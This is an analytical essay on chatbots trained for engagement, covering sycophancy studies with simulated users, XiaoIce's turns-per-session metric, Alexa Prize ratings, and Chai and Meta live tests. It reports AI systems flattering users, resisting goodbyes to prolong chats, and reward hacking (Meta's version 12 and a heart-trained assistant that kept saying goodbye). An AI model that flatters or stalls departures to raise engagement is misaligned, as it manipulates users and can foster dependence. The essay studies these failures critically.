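Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran that test in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*. By their count, 24.6 percent of the simulated users in RLVER's training set secretly want to hear that they did nothing wrong. They trained the same Qwen model with the share of such users set at 0, 12, 24.6 or 50 percent, repeating most versions three times. The model wasn't told what any user wanted.

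They then gave it 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had judged half of the writers to be at fault. A reply counted as an endorsement only if it cleared the writer of blame and named no fault of theirs. Two human annotators checked a sample of the automated labels and mostly agreed with them.

Before training, the model endorsed 34 percent of the writers who were at fault. Training without validation-seeking users left this rate between 34 and 36 percent. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of these users raised the rate by about 3 points according to one automated judge and 4 according to another. Since the rest of the training was the same, this is strong evidence that the mix of users caused the increase.

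The model could still tell the two groups of writers apart. Zhang and colleagues showed this with a measure from signal detection theory,

*d*′ = *z*(share of blameless writers endorsed) − *z*(share of at-fault writers endorsed),

where *z* converts a percentage into its position on a bell curve. Before training, the shares were 61 and 34 percent, which gives a *d*′ of about 0.69. Shares of 73 and 47 percent give the same value. The model would then be just as good at distinguishing the groups but much readier to endorse everyone. In the experiments, *d*′ stayed level or rose slightly while the threshold for endorsement fell.

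Asking for honesty barely helped. Across the versions with 24.6 or 50 percent validation-seekers, the model's endorsement of writers who were at fault rose by 12.7 points when they made no request and by 11.1 points when they asked to be told if they were wrong, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

This is compatible with the selective manipulation that Williams and colleagues found, because their model usually received signs of which users were vulnerable, while Zhang's lacked useful information about its users. When Zhang and colleagues revealed each user's aim during training, their model also became selective. It endorsed at least 96 percent of validation-seekers, whether or not they were at fault. Among other writers, it endorsed those at fault less often than before training. A chatbot that remembers its users might therefore flatter mainly those who reward flattery,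 while one without such information might flatter everyone a little more.

The effect also appeared without the emotion score. In another version, a language model rated the whole conversation from 1 to 10 without seeing the user's aim or emotion score, and its instructions did not mention agreement. Raising the share of validation-seekers from zero to 50 percent still increased endorsement of at-fault writers who asked for honesty by 13.1 points, compared with 17.4 under the emotion reward. The rater could read the users' reactions and probably inferred their preference from them. This makes it more likely that sentiment extracted from ordinary messages would have a similar effect.

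Common tests of sycophancy and empathy again failed to detect the change. Zhang and colleagues also tested models that other groups had trained for empathy and released. When at-fault writers asked for honesty, five of the six usable models endorsed them more often than their original versions did. These models differed in their data and training methods, so the comparison can't show that simulated users caused the increase. The researchers tried penalizing endorsement, but the results varied too much between training runs for them to recommend it.

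### Are simulated users too easy to please?

The main objection to all these experiments is that simulated users may be easier to please than people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that simulated customers were more cooperative and less accusatory than real ones. One simulator gave 4.8 details per message, such as names and order numbers, while people gave 2.6. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that simulated users may agree with a model's errors, and that the model can exploit this during training to win their approval. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) notes that most training of this kind still uses role-playing language models as users, although they are poor stand-ins for people.

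Williams and colleagues replied that their result doesn't depend on typical users being gullible, because it held when only 2 percent were. This is a good answer to the claim that most people would object to harmful advice, but it is less convincing about the consistency of the feedback, because real people often give no rating and may change their minds. The researchers also cited a separate study in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead the people judging them. They said repeatedly deploying a model to collect feedback from real users would be very costly and might be unethical in settings like theirs.

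In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users. *Position* (2026) cites this rollback, among others, as a sign that sycophancy isn't rare. The withdrawal suggests that sycophancy is a concern outside simulations too, but it doesn't show that simulated users predict how much flattery training with real users would produce.

How strongly training favors flattery depends on how much more the simulated user rewards flattery than candor, and a simulator could get that difference wrong in either direction. Easily pleased simulated users therefore don't necessarily exaggerate the problem. If they liked every reply equally, the reward would not push the chatbot toward flattery. Simulations made up of short conversations that each start afresh also can't show whether people would tire of flattery over several weeks. RLVER's conversations lasted at most ten turns.

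Making simulated users harder to please can produce a worse model. Wang and colleagues tried a more demanding simulator that accepted 33.1 percent of the model's strategies, down from 52.4 percent. Their best model scored 66.4 on the usual test when trained with this simulator, compared with 79.2 when trained with the easier one. Even when the demanding simulator played the user in the test, the model trained with it scored 44.7, while the model trained with the easier one scored 59.6. They suggested that a small model learns little when most of its attempts fail.

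*MIMESIS* (2026) instead trained a simulator on human conversations and 13 realistic patterns of behavior. Chatbots trained with this simulator did better than those trained with GPT-5.5 as the user when tested on all nine simulated users that neither group had trained with. This suggests that what they learned wasn't specific to one simulator, although the test users were still programs. A more realistic simulator might not reduce flattery, since many real people enjoy being told they are right.

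## XiaoIce and the turns-per-session metric

Microsoft launched XiaoIce in China in May 2014, two years before Li and colleagues trained chatbots by having them talk to each other. It was the first large chatbot built around engagement, a companion meant to form lasting emotional bonds with its users. Zhou and colleagues, who helped build it, measured its success mainly by conversation-turns per session (CPS). The team used CPS to decide which features worked but did not train the whole system to maximize it.

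### How XiaoIce chose a reply

Zhou and colleagues describe chat as a decision process with two levels. At each turn, the top level selects a skill, such as casual chat, commenting on a picture or reporting the weather, and that skill selects the reply. In theory, the user's responses supply the reward, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected number of conversation turns per session (CPS).

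The actual system was much less unified. Keyword rules and separately trained classifiers chose the skill, and developers wrote the behavior of most of the 230 skills by hand. For open conversation, the system gathered candidate replies from three sources: a database of past conversations, a neural network trained to imitate human replies, and sentences from lectures and news articles. A ranking model scored the candidates, and the system picked at random from those that scored above a threshold.

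The ranking model learned from replies that people had labeled 0, 1 or 2. A 0 meant the reply would probably end the conversation, a 1 that it would probably keep it going, and a 2 that it was empathetic and would drive the conversation forward. The model therefore learned what the labelers expected to keep users talking, which may differ from what actually kept them talking. In one example, where a user complains of a stomach ache, asking whether the user has been drinking hot water gets a 1, while "Come and talk to me, just distract yourself" gets a 2.

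The picture-commenting skill came closer to learning from reactions, because its labels depended on how often users had followed up on a comment. Elsewhere, CPS mattered mostly in A/B tests, which compare users who have a new feature with users who don't. One feature changed the subject when the user's messages became bland, such as "OK" or "I see". It raised the CPS of open conversation by 0.5 in a month-long test. Adding the neural network and the collection of sentences raised it by 0.5 in two weeks, and picture comments doubled CPS in conversations that contained images.

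A component for recognizing and responding to emotion made no significant difference to CPS. Zhou and colleagues still considered it effective, because XiaoIce's active users on the social network Weibo rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months. They give no user count for a comparison group, so the rise may have had other causes. They plan to train the components jointly by reinforcement learning in future work, but say they would first need a good model of what users find rewarding in conversation.

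### From 5 turns to 23

The table shows XiaoIce's growth over six generations. "Active" here means subscribed, so the 660 million may include people who rarely used it.

| Generation | Launch | CPS | Active users | Some of the additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2014 | 5 | 2.9 million | Text chat in China |
| 2 | July 2014 | 7 | 5 million | More platforms, answers from Bing |
| 3 | August 2015 | 19 | 20 million | Images, voice, Japan |
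| 4 | August 2016 | 23 | 150 million | Live video, chat about music and films, United States |
| 5 | August 2017 | 23 | 500 million | Natural voice calls, neural network, India and Indonesia |
| 6 | July 2018 | 23 | 660 million | Emotion component, more smart-device control |

Zhou and colleagues compare XiaoIce's 23 turns per session with 1 to 3 for digital assistants, 9 for conversations between people in their own user study, and 14.6 for the bots in an Amazon contest. These comparisons are weak evidence of quality because people want an assistant to finish quickly, the Amazon bots worked by voice, and the paper doesn't describe the human conversations.

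The cause of the growth is also uncertain. Most of the growth came between July 2014 and August 2015, when the team added images and voice and expanded to Japan. New countries and platforms brought in different people, and users who disliked XiaoIce could leave, which would remove them from the average. The two A/B tests on open conversation account for about one turn of the 18-turn rise, although the team ran other tests.

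After August 2016, CPS stayed at 23 while the number of users more than quadrupled. Zhou and colleagues think that better conversation made up for new skills, such as controlling lights, that shortened chats. That is plausible, but CPS would also have stayed flat if neither change had much effect. The trend shows that many people were willing to have fairly long chats with XiaoIce, but we can't tell why without a control group.

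The longest text session, in China, lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes and had 7,151 turns, or about one every 15 seconds. The record was nearly 24 hours in the United States and 17 in Japan. The team checked that these users were people, not bots. Across about 7,000 sessions, a single session of 7,151 turns raises the average number of turns per session by one.

Zhou and colleagues present these records as evidence that XiaoIce was achieving its goal of long-term relationships. They then say they added the 30-minute timeout for users' health. Later, they warn that XiaoIce's "perfect" personality could give people unrealistic expectations and that some might become addicted.

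### Can a long average prevent gaming?

The team averaged CPS over months partly to make it harder to game. Zhou and colleagues argue that a bot can lengthen a chat with bland prompts such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?", but that few people will want to talk to it again. Useful skills shorten a chat but earn the user's trust. Bland prompts would therefore score better than useful skills in a short test but worse in a long one.

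CPS, like Meta's depth measure, leaves out people who have stopped coming. Suppose 100 people each have ten 20-turn sessions a month. A new version adds bland prompts that stretch every session to 30 turns, and half the users quit after their first session. Total turns fall from 20,000 to 16,500, but CPS rises from 20 to 30. Averaging over six months wouldn't change this, because CPS would fall only if annoyed users kept coming back for shorter chats.

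The XiaoIce team also tracked the number of active users, which would show the loss. Most of the benefit attributed to the long average therefore comes from this second metric.

CPS can also penalize a useful skill permanently. If someone who has ten 20-turn chats a month also starts checking the weather ten times a month, in two turns each time, their CPS drops from 20 to 11. It recovers only if the added trust makes the other chats much longer.

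Logs from Zo, an American chatbot that Microsoft built on XiaoIce's technology, provide a partial check on the claim about loyalty. In *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor*, Brinkman and Grudin (2024) studied the complete chats of 2,000 users and had judges sort the users by main motive. The table shows some of the groups. An exchange is one user message and Zo's reply.

| Main motive | Average sessions | Exchanges per session |
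|---|---|---|
| Games and other skills | 3.3 | 7.5 |
| Conversation | 4.0 | 17.7 |
| Trolling | 4.7 | 18.9 |
| Friendship | 12.2 | 22.8 |
| Romance ("girlfriend") | 10.2 | 40.4 |

People who came to Zo mainly for its skills returned the least, although its designers had expected skills to bring people back. Brinkman and Grudin caution that people who liked Zo less may have preferred the games. Their data can't show how often the same people would have returned without the skills.

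They also found that the 10% of users with the longest average sessions had fewer sessions, and that the 10% with the most sessions had shorter ones. Part of this may be a statistical effect, because an average over only one or two sessions is more likely to be extreme. Still, the finding is a reason not to treat long sessions as a sign of loyalty.

Tracking both CPS and active users over several months would probably catch repeated pleasantries and pointless questions, if they bored enough people into leaving. It would be less reliable at catching provocation, since the trolls' sessions were slightly longer than those of people who came to talk. It wouldn't catch flattery, because users who enjoy it would stay longer and come back.

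User dependence would produce the best scores. Someone who gives up evenings with friends to talk to a chatbot raises its CPS and remains an active user. Dependence also takes time to develop, so a six-month average could reward it more than a two-week test would.

In the Zo logs, many of the users who came for friendship seemed to be young people who complained of having no friends or being bullied. Some users who came to talk about their feelings reacted badly when Zo contradicted itself or seemed unsympathetic. Zo may have helped many of these users, but the two metrics can't distinguish those it helped from those who withdrew from other people.

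### Saying good night to XiaoIce

Some of the published conversations show behavior that these metrics would reward. In one, a man was nervous about being lead singer in a company competition and said his singing was about average for his company. XiaoIce replied, "You are so great!" At his tenth turn, he said he was going to bed. XiaoIce told him to go ahead but added that it was going to see its idol, a pop singer, in its dreams. He asked about the singer, and the chat continued for nine more turns. Zhou and colleagues explain that XiaoIce brought up one of the singer's songs because it had detected that he was about to leave.

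In another conversation, a user wished XiaoIce sweet dreams. It said good night, then asked whether the user knew that controlling dreams could help people relax. A few turns later, the user said again that it was time to sleep, and XiaoIce replied, "It's too cold to sleep." The chat went on for about 15 more turns, and in one of them the user wrote, "I think I am falling in love with you."

XiaoIce could also prolong a chat by putting off an answer. When a new user asked whether it was human, it said, "you'll know it after chatting with me more." Shum and colleagues describe a chat in which a user asked the time. XiaoIce talked around the question before answering, then asked whether the user was planning a trip. They present this as a way to understand the user better and find more interesting subjects. The delay would raise CPS even if the user only wanted the time.

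Other parts of the conversations are harder to criticize. The man in the first conversation was touched by the song XiaoIce played for him. A woman who had recently broken up with her boyfriend said good night in her first message and stayed for more than 30 turns. XiaoIce suggested sleep and said goodbye early on, but she chose to continue. Zhou and colleagues say she regained her confidence, though they cite only the conversation as evidence.

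These examples can't show that CPS caused the behavior. The designers had given XiaoIce the personality of an affectionate 18-year-old girl, and 70 percent of its replies came from its own past conversations, so it could reuse a charming way of resisting a goodbye without being trained to increase turns. The team also chose which conversations to publish, so the examples are better evidence of what the designers considered a success. The same paper says XiaoIce can suggest going to bed when someone tries to start a long conversation at two in the morning, which doesn't fit well with "It's too cold to sleep."

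### Length and ratings in the Alexa Prize

Amazon's Alexa Prize collected ratings that can be compared with conversation length. In this contest, university teams built voice bots for open conversation, with the goal of keeping people engaged for 20 minutes. When a customer asked to chat, Amazon connected them to a randomly chosen bot and afterward asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how they felt about speaking with that bot again.

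Amazon's own analysis of the 2017 contest supported conversation length as a metric. In *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems*, Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues (2018) found a correlation of 0.81 between a bot's median conversation time and its average rating. They acknowledged that misunderstandings can add turns, but judged the effect negligible after reading a random sample of conversations.

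The relation between length and rating nearly disappears in individual conversations. *Sounding Board* (Fang, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) analyzed 160,210 conversations with the bot that won in 2017 and found a correlation of only 0.14, which means length accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in ratings. *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* (Shalyminov, Dušek and Lemon, 2018) found a correlation of 0.11 for Alana, another finalist.

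Both results can be true because a bot that often gives irrelevant answers will have shorter chats and lower ratings on average, and averaging over thousands of users removes most of the effect that differences between people have on the length of a single chat. Length can therefore be a fair way to compare bots even if it is a poor way to judge one conversation, let alone one reply. The 0.81 correlation comes from bots that mostly weren't trained to prolong conversations, and it might not hold for bots that were.

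Fang and colleagues also compared good and bad chats of 36 to 50 turns, which CPS would score about equally. The system judged users to be engaged in 62.5 percent of the topics in chats they rated 5, compared with 28.6 percent in chats they rated 1 or 2. Still, *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2020) reports that no other metric that could be computed without a trained model correlated more closely with ratings than the number of turns.

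Users rated only 43 percent of Sounding Board's conversations and fewer than half of Alana's, so people who hung up in annoyance may be underrepresented in the ratings. This could hide part of the relation between conversation length and satisfaction.

Despite the weak correlation, Shalyminov and colleagues trained a model on conversation length to choose among Alana's candidate replies, labeling replies from long conversations good and replies from short ones bad. They tested whether the model could pick a reply that a user had praised, with words such as "that's pretty cool", over a randomly chosen one. With equal amounts of data, the length model was right 82.4 percent of the time and a model trained on ratings was right 84.7 percent of the time. With more unrated conversations, the length model reached 87 percent.

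This shows that long conversations contain useful information about good replies. But a random reply often doesn't fit the conversation, so the test is easier than choosing among several sensible candidates. Since the test counts praise as success, a model that favored flattery could also do well. The team had removed the longest conversations from the training data, partly because some consisted of users repeating themselves. Longer conversations contained more negative feedback (a correlation of 0.49) as well as more positive feedback (0.67), as one would expect, since more turns leave more room for both.

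Conversation length and ratings both rose during the contests. *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Khatri, Pan and colleagues, 2018) reports that in 2018 the average rating rose by 14 percent to 3.61, while median conversation time rose by 92 percent to 2 minutes 18 seconds. *Conversational AI* (2018) reports that in 2017 the three finalists' average rating rose by about 25 percent, from 2.77 to 3.45, while their median conversation time rose by 14 percent. Percentage changes in a five-point rating aren't directly comparable with percentage changes in time, but a team that tracked only duration would have thought 2018 was by far the better year.

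These trends also don't show that longer conversations made people happier. The teams were changing their bots throughout, and Amazon was improving its speech recognition, which could raise both figures. Amazon's promotions were also bringing in new users. Keeping some users on an unchanged bot over the same months would have helped separate the effect of the teams' work from other causes.

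## Randomized tests on live users at Chai and Meta

Chai and Meta randomly assigned live users to different versions of a bot, which gave them the comparison groups that XiaoIce's growth figures lacked. At Chai, the reward that lengthened conversations the most was the least effective at bringing users back. At Meta, a model trained to earn heart reactions began saying goodbye right after users greeted it.

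### Picking the best of four replies

Irvine and colleagues used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They had trained it further on novels and other literature, because training on ordinary dialogue made its replies bland. They used a separate reward model to pick one of four candidate replies, a method called reranking, rather than retraining GPT-J on users' reactions. Most of the reward models were versions of GPT-2, a much smaller language model.

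In the short tests, one group of users got the chatbot alone and another got the chatbot with a reward model. The team compared mean conversation length over 12 hours, or longer if a group had fewer than 20,000 sessions. A reward model trained on 24 million logged replies made conversations about 50 percent longer. Each tenfold increase in training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in length, while making the reward model ten times larger added only about 5 points.

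The choice of label also affected how much conversations lengthened. With 12 million logged replies, a reward model that predicted whether the conversation would continue lengthened conversations by 51 percent, while one that predicted whether the user would regenerate the reply lengthened them by 21 percent. This difference is expected because the continuation label is almost the same as the metric, conversation length.

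Choosing from eight candidates instead of four lengthened conversations by a further 6.9 percent but doubled the computation required. When the team deliberately delayed replies by one second, conversations became 3.0 percent shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6.1 percent shorter. A two-second delay would therefore cancel most of the benefit of doubling the number of candidates. A fast bot can also look more engaging than a slow one whose replies are just as good.

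The gains varied considerably between tests. Adding the same kind of small reward model to the same chatbot lengthened conversations by 28 percent in one short test and 37 percent in another, a difference well beyond the stated margins of error. Irvine and colleagues warn that Chai's users changed with the time of day and year, so they compare only groups tested at the same time.

### Longer chats and returning users

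The team also ran a 30-day test on new users, with one group for each of three rewards and a fourth for the chatbot alone. The table shows each reward's change relative to the fourth group.

| Reward | Conversation length | Share of replies regenerated | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% ± 4.4 |
| Reply not regenerated | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% ± 4.5 |
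| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% ± 4.5 |

These are relative changes, so a gain of 30 percent would raise retention from, say, 10 percent of users to 13 percent.

All three rewards kept more users than the chatbot alone, so rewarding continuation didn't drive users away on balance. But the continuation reward raised retention only half as much as the regeneration reward, while lengthening conversations more than six times as much. A team choosing among the three by conversation length alone would have released the one that kept the fewest users.

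The paper doesn't specify whether the margins are standard errors or 95 percent intervals. Even if they are standard errors, the 12.6-point gap in retention between the continuation and regeneration rewards is twice its standard error of about 6.3, so it is probably real. The combined reward's 5.6-point lead over the regeneration reward could easily be due to chance.

People pressed the regenerate button slightly less often under the continuation reward than under the reward designed to reduce regeneration. This doesn't support the explanation that the regeneration reward brought people back by removing bad replies, while the continuation reward only kept them for another message. Something else about the replies must have affected retention, and the paper doesn't analyze what it was.

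Chai's length metric may also have distorted the contrast. It excludes conversations of more than 100 messages, so a reward that mainly lengthened already long conversations could show little gain. It also averages over every session in the 30 days, so if the regeneration reward brought back more casual users, their short visits would have lowered that reward's average.

In the 30-day test, retention was 30.3 percent higher and conversations were 16.8 percent longer. The abstract links the two outcomes more closely than this test does, saying that increases of up to 70 percent in conversation length translate into an increase of more than 30 percent in retention. The largest gain in length in the paper's tables is 51 percent.

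### Star ratings and unexamined replies

Chai's app asked users to rate about 5 percent of replies from one to four stars, and 84.3 percent of the ratings were four stars. A reward model that predicted whether a reply would get four stars lengthened conversations by only 1.2 percent, within the margin of error of 2.5. Models that predicted whether it would get at least two or at least three stars lengthened them by 8.7 and 9.8 percent. Irvine and colleagues suggest that avoiding poor replies matters more than finding excellent ones. A low rating is also much more informative than a high one when most people give the top mark almost automatically.

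Parts of the paper are unfinished. It reports "a further X% improvement" for one setting, gives another result a margin of "X%", and contains a note that the researchers "can add a line here". The same results table appears twice. None of this affects the 30-day figures, but it suggests that nobody checked the final text closely.

More seriously, the team didn't examine how the bots behaved. The paper has no counts of questions, compliments, insults or attempts to delay a goodbye, with or without the reward models. This gap matters because Chai's simplest continuation label is the same as the "replied" signal in Pang and colleagues' study. Selecting for that signal made BlenderBot's replies much more controversial than selecting for joy did. The website VoiceRank's summary of a sponsored interview with Chai's founder and engineers mentions engagement-trained models that end every message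 with a question, but it gives no data, and it isn't clear whether Chai's own bots did this.

### Safer bots and blended bots

Chai next tested whether safer bots would lose users. In *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight*, Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023) gave each new user one of five versions of the GPT-J chatbot and counted how many users returned after 30 days. Some versions were trained on edits that users had made to the bots' replies. A separate classifier scored the safety of each version's replies.

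| Version | Safety score | Retention compared with original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.5% | – |
| Trained on safer literature | 60.0% | +13.7% |
| Also trained on users' safe edits | 70.2% | +20.6% |
| Trained on all of users' edits | 45.7% | +27.6% |
| All edits, with a safety filter | 62.2% | +34.5% |

The researchers conclude that moderation can raise retention, up to a point. The best evidence is the comparison between the last two rows, which show results for the same model with and without a filter. However, the paper gives no margins of error, and a gap of that size would have been close to the margin of error in the earlier 30-day test. The researchers also place the ideal safety score between 62.2 and 70.2 percent, a range far too precise to infer from five bots that differed in training data as well as safety.

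Training on users' edits seems to have affected retention more than safety did, so retention didn't simply favor the most offensive version. But the least safe bot kept more users than the safest one, and a company choosing by retention alone between the two unfiltered versions trained on edits would have picked the unsafe one.

In 2024 Chai tested a blend of three of its own models against OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on live users (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Blending Is All You Need*). The three models had 6 to 13 billion parameters each, while the paper lists GPT-3.5 at 175 billion. For every reply, the app picked one of the three at random, and that model could see what the others had written in the conversation. On day 20 of a 30-day test, the blend had higher retention than GPT-3.5. It also did better on a measure of how many people in the original group were active at a given time. This measure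 has an advantage over turns per session because it still counts people who stop coming.

The researchers credit the mix of styles, which they say made conversations more varied. That would fit the MIT testers' complaints about monotonous bots, but the paper reports no measurement of variety. The small models also differed from GPT-3.5 in more than size. They had extra training on conversation and used Chai's reward models to choose replies, and GPT-3.5, which ran through OpenAI's servers, may have been slower. The paper's text says the test had at least 10,000 users per group, but a chart caption says 5,000.

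### Meta's repeated cycle

Meta used engagement differently in its work on AI characters. Nie and colleagues developed 15 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.1, and released the later versions publicly on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger from July 2024. They call the process a flywheel because they train each new version on conversations with the previous one.

Each cycle began with conversations from the current version. The team filtered them for privacy and safety, removed near-duplicates and limited any one character to 3 percent of the sample. Annotators read stored conversations or chatted with the characters, and picked the more engaging of two replies. They also marked unnecessary refusals and stock phrases, and rewrote poor replies. The team trained a reward model on the annotators' choices, used it to select good replies for the new version to imitate, and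 then trained the new version further by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Finally, the team tested the new version against the current one for seven days, usually with 10 percent of traffic in each group.

Nie and colleagues used paid annotators' judgments as the main reward because the signals from real users were noisy even after heavy filtering, whereas they could control the quality and mix of the annotators' comparisons. They tried five user signals and kept only two, continuation and thumbs-up, in the minor role of helping to choose training examples.

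Annotators' choices were also an imperfect guide. Reward models trained on their earlier choices predicted later choices on stored conversations only about 55 to 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For conversations that annotators held themselves, the figure was 50 to 55 percent. Accuracy improved once the models had trained on the new batch, and the team kept collecting fresh comparisons. Fresh conversations helped too. In one live test, reinforcement learning on the latest version's conversations raised engagement depth by 10.6 percent and breadth by 1.6 percent, compared with training on conversations from earlier versions. Any method that learns from a fixed log, as the MIT group's did, lacks this benefit.

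### Gains, and the failure of version 12

The table compares each of the eight versions released after the public launch with the version in use at the time. A win rate is how often a reward model rated the new version's reply above the old one's. One reward model was trained on conversations with users and the other on conversations with Meta's internal testers.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user conversations | Win rate, internal conversations |
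|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% ± 1.3 | +3.5% ± 4.4 | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% ± 1.0 | +1.4% ± 4.5 | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% ± 1.2 | +3.8% ± 3.5 | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% ± 1.0 | +18.2% ± 2.5 | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% ± 0.4 | −2.9% ± 2.7 | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% ± 0.6 | +19.4% ± 2.3 | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% ± 2.4 | +11.2% ± 3.9 | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% ± 0.5 | +5.0% ± 1.0 | 55.7% | 50.3% |

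Six of the eight versions improved both breadth and depth, according to the table in Nie and colleagues' paper. They report seven, but version 8 had slightly lower breadth. Several of the gains are large and well beyond the margins of error.

Version 12 was the best model yet according to the reward model trained on user conversations, which scored it higher in 70.7 percent of comparisons. But in the live test, breadth didn't change and depth fell. The other reward model scored the old version higher. Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Reinforcement learning had produced replies unlike those the first reward model had learned to judge, and its high scores for them were wrong. This is reward hacking in a commercial product, and the team discovered it because it measured the result separately from the reward.

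The team decided afterward that win rates should stay below 65 percent, ideally around 60. Its own results don't support that limit well. Versions 11 and 14, which both exceeded 65 percent on user conversations, had the two largest gains in breadth. According to the text, versions 13 to 15 all kept to the limit, but the table gives version 14 a win rate of 68.1 percent. Apart from version 12, higher win rates mostly went with larger gains in breadth.

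Disagreement between the two reward models is a better warning sign, because models trained on different data are less likely to make the same mistake. For version 12, their win rates differed by 27 points, while the next largest gap was 11. The team now watches for such gaps too, though one failure isn't enough to set a reliable threshold for either measure.

Much of the success may also have come from changes unrelated to how the characters kept people talking. Version 9 let users request images, and Nie and colleagues credit this feature with the version's entire 1.7 percent gain in breadth. They attribute version 10's gain mainly to images that the characters sent unprompted. Between versions 13 and 14, the share of replies in the user's own language rose from 62 to 83 percent for Hindi and from 58 to 92 percent for Spanish. People are more likely to return to a bot that answers in their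 language, so this could explain a good part of version 14's record gain in breadth.

These results are therefore weak evidence about training on implicit reactions. The tests compare whole versions, with many changes at once, so they can't isolate the effect of the two user signals. User engagement still shaped the models, because the team used it to choose between training methods and decide which changes had worked.

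### Emoji, length and stock phrases

Meta tracked the characters' writing style much more closely than Chai had. At one stage, 4.1 percent of replies contained "OMG", 3.3 percent contained "LOL" and 3.2 percent contained "mind blown". The team wrote a program to remove such phrases from the training data, which reduced them by 60 percent in live conversations. The model also sometimes got stuck repeating itself until it reached the length limit. Several fixes, including a penalty for long replies, made this 57.8 percent less common.

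Annotators may prefer a reply just because it is longer or has more emoji. The team therefore discarded pairs of replies that differed too much in either respect, so that the reward model would learn from other differences. Average reply length varied between about 41 and 68 tokens (words or parts of words), with no steady increase.

Emoji were harder to control. Nie and colleagues removed all emoji from the reward model's input, but over 120 training steps the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48. They conclude that the chatbot was copying and amplifying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. That is plausible, since language models imitate the text in their context. Another possible explanation is that the reward model gave higher scores to excited replies, which tend to contain emoji.

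The paper attributes version 12's failure partly to excessive emoji, which it says spiked in versions 11 and 12. But its appendix reports emoji in 20.2 percent of version 10's replies, 15.9 percent of version 11's, and 16.7 percent of version 12's. The two claims may be based on different sets of conversations. Even if emoji did spike in both versions, version 11 had one of the largest gains in depth, so emoji alone can't explain why version 12 failed.

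The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from 47.3 percent in version 1 to 63.0 percent in version 8, and the team considers this an improvement. The MIT bots also became more cheerful with training, and testers rated them lower. Cheerfulness evidently didn't prevent Meta's later gains, but none of the published measures covers flattery, needless questions or attempts to prolong a goodbye, so readers can't tell from them whether those also increased.

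### Training for hearts

Another team at Meta did train directly on a user signal. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart, or "love", reaction that people can add to a message from the Meta AI assistant. They call hearts implicit, though users give them on purpose. Only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart.

The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active one to two weeks later. After controlling for how much people used the assistant that day, an increase of 10 percentage points in the share of messages with hearts was associated with 8 percent higher odds of returning, compared with 5 percent for thumbs-up. But people who like the assistant will both give hearts and come back, so the correlation doesn't mean that earning more hearts would make anyone return.

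Researchers at Meta trained a reward model on a million replies, of which 100,000 had received hearts. It was good at predicting how a whole version of the assistant would fare. Across ten earlier versions, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. But it was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalized proper refusals because people rarely give them hearts.

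Han and colleagues then trained three copies of a Llama 3 model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on hearts, and tested all three on live users.

| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts, compared with no heart reward | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

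The heavily trained model earned more hearts, but it was less helpful and repeatedly said goodbye. When one user greeted the assistant, a high-scoring reply was to say it had been nice chatting and wish the user a wonderful day. Another user typed gibberish several times and got a farewell each time.

The cause was in the data, where messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. People often give one as they finish a conversation. The model learned to produce the farewell without the pleasant conversation that normally comes before it. The MIT group's 2020 bot had a similar problem and answered "what's up?" by wishing the user a great day. Using a far larger model and separate rewards for helpfulness and safety hadn't removed the problem.

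In a million replies, the heavily trained model would receive about 1,280 hearts, compared with about 1,000 for the baseline, but it would also say "bye" in nearly 21,000 more replies. The researchers report visible reward hacking only in this model, but the moderately trained one also said "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline. Both trained models asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

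The 28 percent gain is much larger than chance would explain. The 9.7 percent gain is less certain. Its published margin of error only just excludes zero, and the true margin is wider because the calculation treats every message as independent, even though one enthusiastic user can give many hearts.

Training for hearts thus made the assistant end conversations. Chai's continuation label would have counted those farewells as failures. The paper gives no figures for how the three models affected retention or conversation length, so it doesn't show whether users who received more goodbyes came back less often. Han and colleagues propose rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores high on helpfulness, which should allow a goodbye when the user is leaving and discourage it otherwise.

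### The case for engagement as the goal

Both companies defend engagement as the right goal for this kind of product. Irvine and colleagues argue that a social chatbot exists to entertain, so its developers should measure whether it does. In their view, users show whether the app holds their interest by staying or leaving. Chai Research's *AI Post Training* similarly describes the company's research as work on retention and engagement. Nie and colleagues point out that developers can test whether an assistant's answers are correct but have no comparable test for whether a chatbot is good company.

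This argument is reasonable for interactive fiction. A novel can succeed without improving its reader's life, and someone who freely returns to a story after a month probably enjoys it. Chai's 30-day test also suggests that retention is harder to raise with simple tricks than the length of a single chat.

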